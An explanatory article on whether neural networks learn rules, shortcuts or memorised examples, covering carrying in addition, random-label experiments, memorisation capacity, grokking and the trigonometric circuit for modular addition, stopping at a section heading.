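# Whether neural networks learn rules or memorise patterns, and what training on fresh random inputs does

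## What it means to learn a rule, a shortcut or the examples themselves

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs. The numbers it multiplies by are its *weights*. They start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them until the outputs come close to the correct ones. Because the procedure checks only the outputs, a trained network that answers addition problems correctly may be carrying out addition, or it may be doing something else that produces the same answers on the problems it has been given. Researchers have studied the difference mostly on small tasks such as arithmetic, where they can work out the right answer for every possible input.

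### Training, testing and the transformer

A neural network is trained on a *training set* of examples, each an input paired with its correct output. For each example, the training procedure computes the *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct one. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and a *gradient step* moves all the weights slightly in those directions. Each step usually uses a small batch of examples. A full pass through the training set is an *epoch*, and training often runs for many epochs, so each example is used many times. To check whether the network has learned anything useful beyond those examples, researchers hold back a *test set* that is not used in training. A network *generalises* if it does well on the test set.

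Many of the networks in the experiments below are *transformers*, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (a word, part of a word, or a single digit) and turns each into a list of numbers. Attention layers then move information between positions, and small networks between those layers process the information at each position. The transformer writes its answer one token at a time, normally from left to right. This order is awkward for addition because the leftmost digit can depend on a carry that starts at the far right.

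### Three ways to answer an addition problem

Asking whether a network memorises or understands conflates three outcomes. Take a network trained on sums of two eight-digit numbers.

The network may have stored its examples, in effect as a lookup table. There are 10¹⁶ possible sums of this kind, so even a billion examples would cover only one in ten million, and the network would have to guess the rest.

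The network may instead have learned a shortcut. For example, it might work out each digit of the answer by adding the two digits in that column and checking only the five columns to the right for a carry. This nearly always works, because a column passes a carry along only when its two digits sum to 9. With a smaller sum it never produces a carry, and with a larger sum it always does. The shortcut fails only when those five columns all sum to 9 and a carry enters them from the right.

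The remaining possibility is that the network learns a rule, which here means carrying correctly however far the carry has to run. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) gives an exact version that suits a machine writing the answer from left to right. The rule labels each column 0 if its digits sum to 8 or less, 1 if they sum to 10 or more, and U, for uncertain, if they sum to 9. A units column that sums to 9 is labelled 0, because no carry can enter it. Each U then takes the label of the nearest column to its right that has a 0 or a 1. In 99,999,999 + 1, the labels are seven U's followed by a 1, so every U becomes a 1 and the answer begins with an extra digit.

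| Method | A sum from the training set: 48,207,315 + 36,914,628 | A new random sum: 70,653,182 + 15,298,477 | 99,999,999 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 85,121,943 (right) | no entry, a guess | no entry, a guess |
| Five-column shortcut | 85,121,943 (right) | 85,951,659 (right) | 99,000,000 (wrong) |
| Full carrying | 85,121,943 (right) | 85,951,659 (right) | 100,000,000 (right) |

A test on new random sums easily detects a lookup table, which gets almost none of them right, but it rarely distinguishes the shortcut from full carrying. If every digit is random, the five-column shortcut gets only about one sum in 74,000 wrong, so it has roughly an 87% chance of a perfect score on a test of 10,000 new sums.

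A real network can learn a shortcut that works for most sums but fails on some. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit sums. It did well on the others, which rules out a lookup table, but it could not reliably do 445 + 555, where the carry has to run through several columns. According to later work by Quirke and colleagues, such a network accounts for a carry produced in the next column to the right, but not for one that column passes on from further right, so it answers 555 + 446 with 0901. They then trained two- and three-layer networks on data with many more long carries, and 29 of their 46 models made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions.

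An older experiment shows that random tests can miss such a fault. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) trained a network that can take inputs of any length to add. Their trained adders got more than 99% of random sums right, on numbers much longer than any in training and with a single wrong digit counting as failure, but they still failed on long carries. In decimal addition the chance that a carry runs through *k* columns is about 10⁻ᵏ, so long carries rarely appear in random training or test data. Price and colleagues then trained the same decimal adder 1,121 times, changing only the random seed, and measured the carry length at which each copy started to fail more than half the time. For 94% of the copies this was between 7 and 9 digits. About 5.5% lasted to 33 or more, and the best reached 112. The same task and kind of data therefore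 produced shortcuts that worked up to very different carry lengths, and even the best copy had not learned to carry without limit. Adding long carries to the training data raised the limit but did not remove it. With 20-digit training numbers, a network would usually manage a carry of length 20 and fail at 30.

Language models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text can have the same weakness. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, small and old by current standards, and concluded that they look only one column ahead for a carry. In 147 + 255, the middle digits sum to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on whether the last column carries. A model that looks only one column ahead can't tell, and its first digit is a toss-up between 3 and 4. The paper calculates that this heuristic should get the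 first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the measured results for two of the models, Gemma and Mistral. But that calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. A sum of 9 is the most common, arising from ten of the hundred digit pairs, so the expected figure for random digits is 95%. Mistral's 94.6% without a worked example in the prompt fits that well, while Gemma's 97.1% fits less well. Stronger evidence comes from hand-built problems sorted by the kind of carry, where both models struggled with the first digit when the middle column summed to 9 and succeeded otherwise.

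### The random-label experiment

A network's size alone does not determine whether it stores its examples or finds something more general. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested what large networks can store. They replaced every label in two standard collections of labelled photographs with a random one, then trained the usual image-recognition networks on the result. The collections were CIFAR10, with 50,000 training pictures in 10 classes, and ImageNet, with about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. The figures below come from runs without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

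| Network and pictures | Labels | Accuracy on training set | Accuracy on test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

A random label has nothing to do with its picture, so the only way to get it right is to store it. The test scores on random labels are what guessing would give. Zhang and colleagues did not have to retune anything to get this result, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. Networks also fitted pictures made of pure noise. What made storage possible was repetition: each picture kept its random label from one epoch to the next, and the fit set in after the network had gone through the set several times. (Fresh sampling, which draws new inputs at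 every training step, takes that repetition away.)

Zhang and colleagues also proved that storage is cheap. For any *n* distinct inputs of *d* numbers each, and any target values whatever, there is a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights that reproduces every target. The construction is short. Choose a direction *a* so that the inputs, projected onto it, land at *n* different points on a line. Place one threshold *b*ⱼ just before each point, and let the network compute

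*c*(*x*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ · max(*a*·*x* − *b*ⱼ, 0).

Each term is zero until *x* passes its threshold. The output at the leftmost input therefore depends on *w*₁ alone, the output at the next on *w*₁ and *w*₂, and so on, so one can solve for the *w*'s in order and hit every target exactly. For CIFAR10, with the pictures cropped as in the experiment, this takes about 102,000 weights, far fewer than the 1.65 million in the small Inception network.

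So a network that generalises on true labels had enough capacity to store every example, and neither that capacity nor its training score shows whether it memorised them or learned a rule. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) write in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that we could learn "nothing at all" about performance on unseen examples from training performance. The random-label result was especially damaging to one research programme. According to *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective on the Alignment Forum, theorists in 2016 hoped to explain generalisation by showing that the functions networks can learn are simple in some measurable sense. Any measure that depends only on the class of networks and the training method, not on the data, is the same for true and random labels, so it cannot explain why the test scores differ.

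The experiment does not show that networks store their examples when the labels are true. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, found signs that such networks do something different. They generated pictures that strongly triggered each class in one network and showed them to other networks. Networks trained on true labels responded almost alike, even when their designs differed, while two networks of the same design trained on random labels responded differently. This suggests that the networks trained on true labels learned a common pattern, but that pattern may be a shortcut, and photographs, unlike addition, have no exact rule to check it against.

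### When a network implements an algorithm

The claim that one adder carries and another takes a shortcut is about which algorithm each implements, but there is no agreed account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Under one standard, based only on inputs and outputs, a network implements addition if it gives the right sum for every pair of numbers in the domain, including pairs that training would never produce. This sense of "rule" is the one that matters for telling a rule from a shortcut, since the two must give different answers on some input.

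This standard cannot show how the network gets its answers, because very different procedures can have identical outputs. School addition from right to left and the left-to-right method with its U's agree on every sum. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, use a simpler pair, in which doubling a number and then adding 2 gives the same answer as adding 1 and then doubling. The standard is also impractical, because nobody can run 10¹⁶ tests.

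A stricter standard requires the steps of the algorithm to match parts of the network, called *circuits*, that carry out identifiable computations. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) reports such a match in small two-layer transformers, where the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column and the second determines where a carry is needed and applies it. The usual test is to copy one internal value from one run of the network into another. For example, 252 + 163 produces a carry from the tens column, while 231 + 124 does not. Researchers run the network on both sums, then copy the internal activity that is supposed to represent "carry from the tens" into the run for 231 + 124, changing nothing else. If the answer changes from 355 to 455, the network has responded as the carrying algorithm would.

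But the activity that holds the carry seldom sits in a single neuron, so researchers use a search program to find a transformation of the network's activity that reveals it. This step leads to the strongest objection to the approach. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the transformation can be. In one experiment, they got a perfect score from untrained language models with random weights on swap tests for an algorithm that works out which person in a sentence receives something. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that without constraints on the transformation, "every neural network implements every algorithm".

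Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that allowing only simple, linear transformations is not enough either. They imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects, and add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. No other part of the model uses this neuron, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. But a linear transformation can link the unused neuron to the direction that controls the verb, and a swap test will then wrongly suggest that the subject's gender decides between "is" and "are". They also found such features in trained models, including on two-digit addition.

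This is a serious problem for claims that rest on a fitted transformation and a high swap score, but less so for cruder evidence. Quirke and colleagues took a network trained to add five-digit numbers, kept the 48 of its 152 components that their analysis had picked out, and overwrote the rest with average values. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 components chosen at random. This comparison uses no fitted transformation, but they ran it on only one trained copy.

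Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, proposes a third standard, that what a network implements depends on how quickly it learns related tasks. A network that doubles and then adds 2 needs one adjustment to produce 4*x* + 2 and two to produce 4*x* + 4. A network that adds 1 and then doubles needs two adjustments for the first task and one for the second. A network that has only memorised four outputs has to change all four in either case, so it should learn neither task faster than the other, which would distinguish it from the networks that compute their outputs.

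Morrison and colleagues tested this on 100 small networks, all trained to compute 2*x* + 2. They retrained each network on six pairs of new tasks and noted which task in each pair it learned faster. The results suggested that 13 networks doubled first and 54 added first, and were unclear for the remaining 33. They calculated that the probability of getting so many clear cases by chance was below one in ten trillion, but they assumed that the six pairs were independent. The pairs are close variants of one another (4*x* + 2 against 4*x* + 4, 8*x* + 2 against 8*x* + 8), so anything that makes a network learn one task faster in the first pair will probably have the same effect in the others. The networks do differ in some stable way, but it is less clear that they use different algorithms, because neither their outputs nor the standard comparisons of their internal activity corresponded to the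 difference.

The deeper objection comes from a network that Morrison and colleagues built by hand, small enough to read its steps directly: it doubles and then adds 2. When they retrained it by ordinary gradient descent, its learning speeds matched this description. When they added a term to the loss that pulls the weights towards one another, the same network, with the same starting weights, counted as adding 1 and then doubling. Morrison accepts this and holds that a network's algorithm depends partly on its learning rule. That is hard to reconcile with the ordinary question of how an adder will answer 99,999,999 + 1. Its answer depends on its current weights, however it might later be retrained, and it would still give an answer if those weights were permanently frozen.

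## How networks memorise examples, and why more data can favour a rule

The random-label experiment showed that a large network can store every example it trains on. Networks trained on arithmetic still often learn a rule, sometimes long after they have stored the examples. The explanations involve how much a network can store, how quickly it can store it, and how large its weights must grow to do so.

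### How much a network can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of small language models by training them on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Picking one item out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, the information in 11 yes-or-no answers, so each sequence held 64 × 11 = 704 bits, with no pattern for a network to find. After training, they calculated how many bits were needed to write down each sequence using the network's predictions. A network that predicts every token with near certainty saves almost all 704 bits, and one that has learned nothing about the sequence saves none. The total saving over the training set is the amount the network has memorised.

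For each network, this total rose with the number of sequences and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. One network with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, or 36,000 sequences. Using 32 binary digits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so the networks did not use most of the extra precision for storage. Morris and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

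Other measurements are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports 0.785 bits per weight for small transformers trained on random answers to arithmetic problems. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) reports 0.5 to 1 bit per weight for random strings of 100 binary digits. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the networks, training lengths and scoring differed. Nguyen and colleagues counted a string only once the network predicted 90% of its digits, while Morris and colleagues gave credit for partly learned sequences. All three studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, which is a safer conclusion than any single rate.

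A network also needs repetition to fill its capacity. In one run by Morris and colleagues, a network trained on 8 million sequences stored only 1.98 million bits, even though it saw each one about 250 times. With fewer sequences to learn, it stored about 3.6 million. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a more extreme case with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an existing language model. After 16,000 training steps on the largest dataset, the adapter had not stored a single sequence by the paper's measure. It had learned only what random tokens look like in general, so unseen random sequences also took fewer bits to encode.

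The number of repeats a network needs to memorise a string depends on its size and on what it has already memorised. Nguyen and colleagues trained transformers on 100,000 random strings, showing some far more often than others. Larger networks needed fewer showings per string. Within a single run, the network learned the rarer strings later, and after fewer showings than the common ones. Halfway through some runs, the researchers replaced all the strings with new random ones. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer network, with 57 million weights, learned some of the new strings from a single showing. The researchers call this *meta-memorization*. They trace it to the attention layers, which learn a reusable way of identifying the string, while the small networks after them store its contents.

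These rates limit how large a lookup table a network can store. At 3.6 bits per weight, a network with a billion weights could store the answers to roughly 130 million eight-digit sums, about one in 75 million of all such sums. For smaller tasks, it could easily store the whole table.

### Grokking

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round as on a clock. Modulo 97, the number after 96 is 0, so 90 + 20 = 13, and a table with 97 rows and 97 columns holds every sum. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of such a table and tested them on the rest. They tried addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials modulo 97, and also combining the 120 reorderings of five objects. The network received each number as an abstract symbol, with no digits to show its size, so it had to infer the missing entries from the others, much as in a Sudoku.

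In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the division table, or 4,656 problems. The network got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000, and its accuracy became nearly perfect only around step 1,000,000. They named this late rise in accuracy on unseen inputs *grokking*.

The network still had spare capacity. Storing 4,656 answers takes about 31,000 bits, and the transformer's roughly 400,000 weights could hold ten times that even at Song and Ye's low rate. Morris and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, accuracy on unseen passages started to improve only when the dataset exceeded the network's capacity. They suggest that a full network has to share information between examples, which leads it to general patterns. That idea may hold for text, but it does not explain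 why a network with spare capacity would stop using a memorised table that already works.

The delay before generalisation depends strongly on the amount of data. On the reordering task, with 25–30% of the table in training, removing one more percentage point of the table raised the typical time to generalise by 40–50%, which makes it five to eight times longer over five points. The time to fit the training set hardly changed. For addition modulo 113, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports grokking with 30–50% of the table, immediate generalisation with 60% or more, and no generalisation within 40,000 epochs with 10% or 20%. Power and colleagues' networks never generalised on some operations within the training budget. On *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, they failed to generalise even with 95% of the table.

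*Weight decay*, a common addition to training, also affects generalisation. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient steps keep pushing it up. In its simplest form, it is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. On the reordering task, it more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most other changes to training that Power and colleagues tried. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a formula to 297 runs that grokked. The time to generalise depended most steeply on the fraction of the table used for training, and doubling the weight decay shortened that time by about 36%.

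### Two cost curves

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation that connects these two influences. Training continues after the network gets every answer right. The network gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct answer approaches 1, so gradient steps keep raising that answer's score, usually by making the weights larger. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and training settles where the two effects balance.

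Suppose the network contains two mechanisms that both get every training example right, one by storing the answers and the other by computing them with a rule. The penalty is lower if the network uses the mechanism that needs smaller weights to reach a given level of confidence. Varma and colleagues call that mechanism more *efficient*.

Storing becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because each new example needs an adjustment to the weights. A rule already gives the right answer for the new example, so it needs no adjustment. If *D* is the number of distinct training examples, *c* the cost of storing each one and *r* the cost of the rule, the two curves are

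cost of storing = *c* × *D*,  cost of the rule = *r*,

and they cross at the *critical dataset size*, *D* = *r*/*c*. The real storage curve need not be straight, as long as it rises. The table uses invented numbers, with *c* = 0.02 and *r* = 60, where cost means the sum of squared weights needed for some fixed level of confidence.

| Training examples | Cost of storing (invented) | Cost of the rule (invented) | Cheaper |
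|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 60 | storing |
| 1,500 | 30 | 60 | storing |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 | equal |
| 6,000 | 120 | 60 | rule |

If a network has memorised 6,000 training examples, switching to the rule would halve its weight-decay penalty, and it can make the switch without getting any of those examples wrong along the way. With 1,500 examples, the switch would double the penalty, so weight decay does not favour the rule. Stronger weight decay multiplies the penalties for memorising and for the rule by the same factor, so they are still equal at the same number of examples.

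This explains why the network eventually relies on the rule. The delay also requires the network to learn the rule more slowly than it memorises the examples. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation where both mechanisms were ready-made tables and training adjusted only their strengths. Test accuracy rose late when the rule was both more efficient than memorising and slower to learn. When they made the rule less efficient, the network never came to rely on it, and when they made it equally quick to learn, there was no delay.

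*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives a still smaller example, in which weight decay changes what a network computes while its training answers stay right. The model has two weights and computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, which any two weights that sum to 2 will fit. Starting from −1 and 1, gradient descent moves both weights up equally and reaches roughly 0 and 2 within about ten steps. The model then ignores the first number and doubles the second, so it would answer 3 + 5 with 10. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights to 1 and 1, which lowers the sum of their squares from about 4 to 2, and the model then adds any two numbers correctly.

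But weight decay led to addition here only because addition happens to fit the training example with the lowest weight penalty. If the task had been to double the second number, the same example would have led to the same weights, and so to the wrong rule. The same problem arises in larger networks. The weight penalty for the five-column shortcut for addition also stops growing once the network has learned it, so a larger dataset favours the shortcut over a lookup table, just as it favours full carrying. The argument gives no reason to expect a rule over a shortcut that fits all the training data with a lower penalty.

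### Testing the cost account

Varma and colleagues tested the argument on addition modulo 113, using one-layer transformers. To measure how large the weights must be to memorise examples, they trained networks on random answers, which leave no rule to learn. To measure how large they must be to apply the rule, they trained networks on large parts of the true addition table and kept only those whose scores came almost entirely from the known mechanism for modular addition. For a given level of confidence, the weights of the memorising networks grew with the number of examples, while those of the rule-following networks did not. Weight size also varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random seed, so the critical dataset size differs from run to run.

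A more striking prediction was that a network could lose a rule it had already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table, then continued training them on only part of it. If the part was large enough, the networks still answered the problems that had been removed correctly. Below a certain size, their accuracy on those problems fell almost to zero, which Varma and colleagues call *ungrokking*. The drop was sharp and came at the same dataset size whatever the strength of the weight decay, as the two curves imply. They found the same pattern on other tasks. Ordinary forgetting would not produce such a threshold, because a network that had only stored the full table should start losing the removed entries as soon as it was no longer trained on them.

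Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of the two mechanisms and therefore middling accuracy. The theory does not determine whether this will happen, because the outcome depends on how a mechanism's scores grow with its weights. Suppose both mechanisms incur the same weight penalty at full strength. If scores grow in proportion to the weights, running both at half strength incurs half the penalty of running one at full strength. If scores grow with the cube of the weights, it incurs 26% more, and one mechanism should take over. Varma and colleagues tested this by training 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples each, or 12–16% of the table. At least six ended with middling accuracy, known as *semi-grokking*, including one at 83%. This is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking, since the theory allowed either outcome and few runs showed semi-grokking clearly.

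Many of the other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. This casts doubt on reports that networks cannot grok below some fraction of the table. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), for instance, all 16 networks trained on a quarter of a modular table fitted their training examples, but none generalised before training ended. A quarter of a table modulo 113 is about 3,200 examples, well above the sizes at which some of Varma and colleagues' networks eventually generalised, so such failures may only mean that training was too short.

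The same doubt applies to network size. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that wider transformers reached near-perfect accuracy with fewer examples, and concluded that the critical dataset size falls as networks grow. The storage argument does not predict this, because a larger network can also store more examples. The paper measured accuracy at the end of training, so the wider networks may simply have learned the rule faster.

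### Other explanations of the delay

The efficiency explanation's main weakness is that it depends on weight decay, which Power and colleagues did not use in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has its own, weaker tendency towards efficient solutions, and that weight decay adds to it. This would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay but still happens. It does not easily fit a network that, according to *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), grokked modular addition without weight decay while its weights were growing. That network was part of experiments by Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), who offered a different explanation in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*.

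Kumar and colleagues explain grokking in terms of *features*, the quantities that a network computes from its input and combines into an answer. In what they call lazy training, the features stay close to their random starting values and the network learns only how to combine them. In rich training, the features also change to suit the task. On this view, a network groks if it first fits the examples with poor features and learns better ones later. The starting features must also suit the task badly, and the dataset must be large enough for the network to generalise eventually but not so large that it does so at once.

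Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, proved a version of this for addition modulo a prime *p*. The network receives numbers as arbitrary symbols, so its starting features treat them all alike and suit the addition table no better than the same table with the symbols shuffled. They showed that a method that keeps such features fixed can fit the training set perfectly, but can't do well on the rest of the table unless it trains on at least some constant fraction of the entries, however large *p* is. A two-layer network that learns its features and keeps its largest weight small needs only about *p*^(5/3) of the *p*² entries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so the fraction it needs falls by more than half when *p* becomes ten times larger. In their experiments, the features barely changed until the network had fitted the training set, then changed a great deal.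 Starting with smaller weights removed the delay.

Slow-changing features would fill a gap in Varma and colleagues' account, which does not explain why networks are slow to learn the rule. Mohamadi and colleagues, in turn, rely partly on small weights to prove that the final network generalises. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two ideas, describing a fast phase in which the network fits the data with nearly fixed features and a slow one in which it drifts towards a better solution with smaller weights.

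Researchers disagree more about the role of the weights' overall size. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argued that networks generalise only when this size is moderate, and that grokking is the slow shrinking of overly large weights to that size. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this idea by holding the overall size fixed throughout training. Their networks grokked at every size they chose, but took exponentially longer at larger sizes. Weight size therefore affected only when the networks generalised, at least in networks without layers that automatically rescale internal values. Training could still favour the mechanism that produces more confidence for the same weight, because even with a fixed total, a network lowers its loss by giving that mechanism more of the total.

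*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) gives weight decay a smaller role. Once a network has fitted its training set, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores, which changes none of its answers. Eventually the scores grow so large that rounding errors stop the network from learning. Weight decay may help mainly by preventing this. That could well explain why some networks without weight decay never generalise, but it doesn't obviously explain ungrokking, where, at a particular dataset size, a network loses a rule it already has.

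Song and Ye asked why some networks generalise without a delay. They trained networks on half of the division table for various primes, and compared how long the networks took to generalise with how long they took to memorise the same amount of random data. Memorising time depended almost entirely on the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. By their fitted formula, memorising takes about 37 epochs when the data would fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they would fill half. A small network may therefore learn the rule before it has time to memorise the examples, even if it has room for all of them. Grokking began at roughly the network size where memorising became faster than generalising, although the actual size was typically about a third smaller than predicted. More data can thus favour a rule in a second way, by slowing down memorising.

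The sudden jump in accuracy can also mislead. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied a linear model learning to copy another linear model, and counted an answer as correct if its error was below a fixed threshold. The errors on training and test data both fell smoothly, with the test error slightly behind. Accuracy jumped when each error crossed the threshold, so the test jump came later, although nothing special happened inside the model at that moment. With λ as the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples, and η as the learning rate, the delay is approximately

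ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²).

Increasing the number of examples per dimension from 1.1 to 10 makes it about 1,700 times shorter. With fewer examples than dimensions, the test error never reaches zero. So more data helps here too, even though there is no stored table for the rule to replace.

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that involves no neural network. A delayed jump alone therefore does not show that a network has switched from storing examples to using a rule. But Levi and colleagues' explanation does not fit the original experiment well. In Power and colleagues' division run, the loss on unseen problems rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell, so for most of the delay the network was getting worse on them rather than slowly approaching a threshold.

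### Coverage and chance in a very small network

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, July 2026) reported many repeated runs of a transformer with only 11,856 weights. The tasks were sums and products modulo 10 or less, and a run counted as grokking if its best accuracy on unseen problems reached 70%. *Coverage*, the fraction of all possible problems in the training set, mattered most. On (*ab* + *cd*) modulo 10, which has 10,000 possible inputs, none of ten runs grokked with about 8% coverage, four of ten did with 20%, and all five did with 40%. A researcher who had tried only the smallest training set might have concluded that the task was too hard for the network.

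The required coverage also depended on the number of possible answers. Modulo 7, all three runs succeeded with 10% coverage. However, the number of examples is probably more basic than coverage. In the cost account, the critical size is a number of examples, and Mohamadi and colleagues' result implies that the fraction needed falls as the table grows.

Ootani also split the task between two networks, one for multiplication and one for addition, and trained each on 80 examples. These covered 80% of each small table, whereas the same 160 examples would cover only 1.6% of the combined task. With suitable weight decay, the pair succeeded in all ten runs and a single network in none. Training a single network to write out the intermediate steps did not help. Yet some of the addition networks had mostly memorised their examples, which can look like learning the rule when the examples cover most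 of a small table. In one pair, accuracy was 97% when the addition network had trained on the final addition and 10% when it had not.

The outcome of a single run could depend on rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. Ootani trained 300 pairs of networks to add modulo 10, with the same seed and data within each pair, and changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order of additions. In 49 pairs, one network succeeded and the other failed. One seed went from 80% accuracy to zero, another from 25% to 100%. The number of successful runs changed little, from 74 to 81 out of 300. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, but the numbers of successful runs were nearly equal, at 86 and 85.

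These results may not carry over to larger networks. Most of the runs also did not show grokking in the original sense, because accuracy on unseen problems rose soon after accuracy on the training set. The test was coarse, since there are only 100 sums of two digits. With 80 in training, at most 20 remain, so a single answer changes the score by at least five percentage points and can move a run across the 70% threshold. This explains some of the reversals, but not a fall from 80% to zero.

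## What a learned rule looks like inside a network

Most of the grokking experiments use modular addition, and it is also the task for which researchers have most completely read a learned rule from a network's weights. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. The network represented the numbers as points on circles and added them by adding their angles.

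### Adding angles

Adding 5 to 10 on a clock means turning the hand five hours further, to 3. The network does much the same with the coordinates of points on a circle. For a modulus *p*, let *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, where the whole number *k* is the *frequency*. The number *a* corresponds to the point at angle *wa*, with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Consecutive numbers are next to each other at frequency 1, two places apart at frequency 2, and so on.

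The first layer turns each input into these coordinates, for a few frequencies at once. The attention layer and the neurons after it combine the coordinates according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The results are the coordinates of the point at angle *w*(*a* + *b*). A sum larger than *p* just goes round the circle again, so wrapping needs no separate step. The output layer then gives every candidate answer *c* the score

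cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*).

At each frequency, a candidate's score is the cosine of the angle between the sum's point and the candidate's point. It equals 1 if the two points coincide and is smaller otherwise. The network adds the scores from all its frequencies and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

Take 3 + 6 modulo 7, where the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, the numbers are 51.4° apart, so 3 is at 154.3°, with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43), and 6 is at 308.6°, with coordinates (0.62, −0.78). The first identity gives (−0.90 × 0.62) − (0.43 × −0.78) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is at 102.9°, which is where 2 sits. The scores are:

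| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, score only 0.38 less. Adding a second frequency, 2, puts those neighbours further from the right answer on the circle and increases the lead to 1.60. With a single frequency, the lead is much smaller for large moduli. Modulo 113, it is only 0.0015, which a little noise would wipe out. Nanda's network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6, because no wrong answer is close to the right one on all five circles.

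The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with the modulus. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough. By their formula, four frequencies picked at random have at least a 50% chance of giving a lead above 0.4 modulo 113, and six have the same chance of a lead above 0.6 modulo 1,130. In their trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

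### Evidence from removing parts

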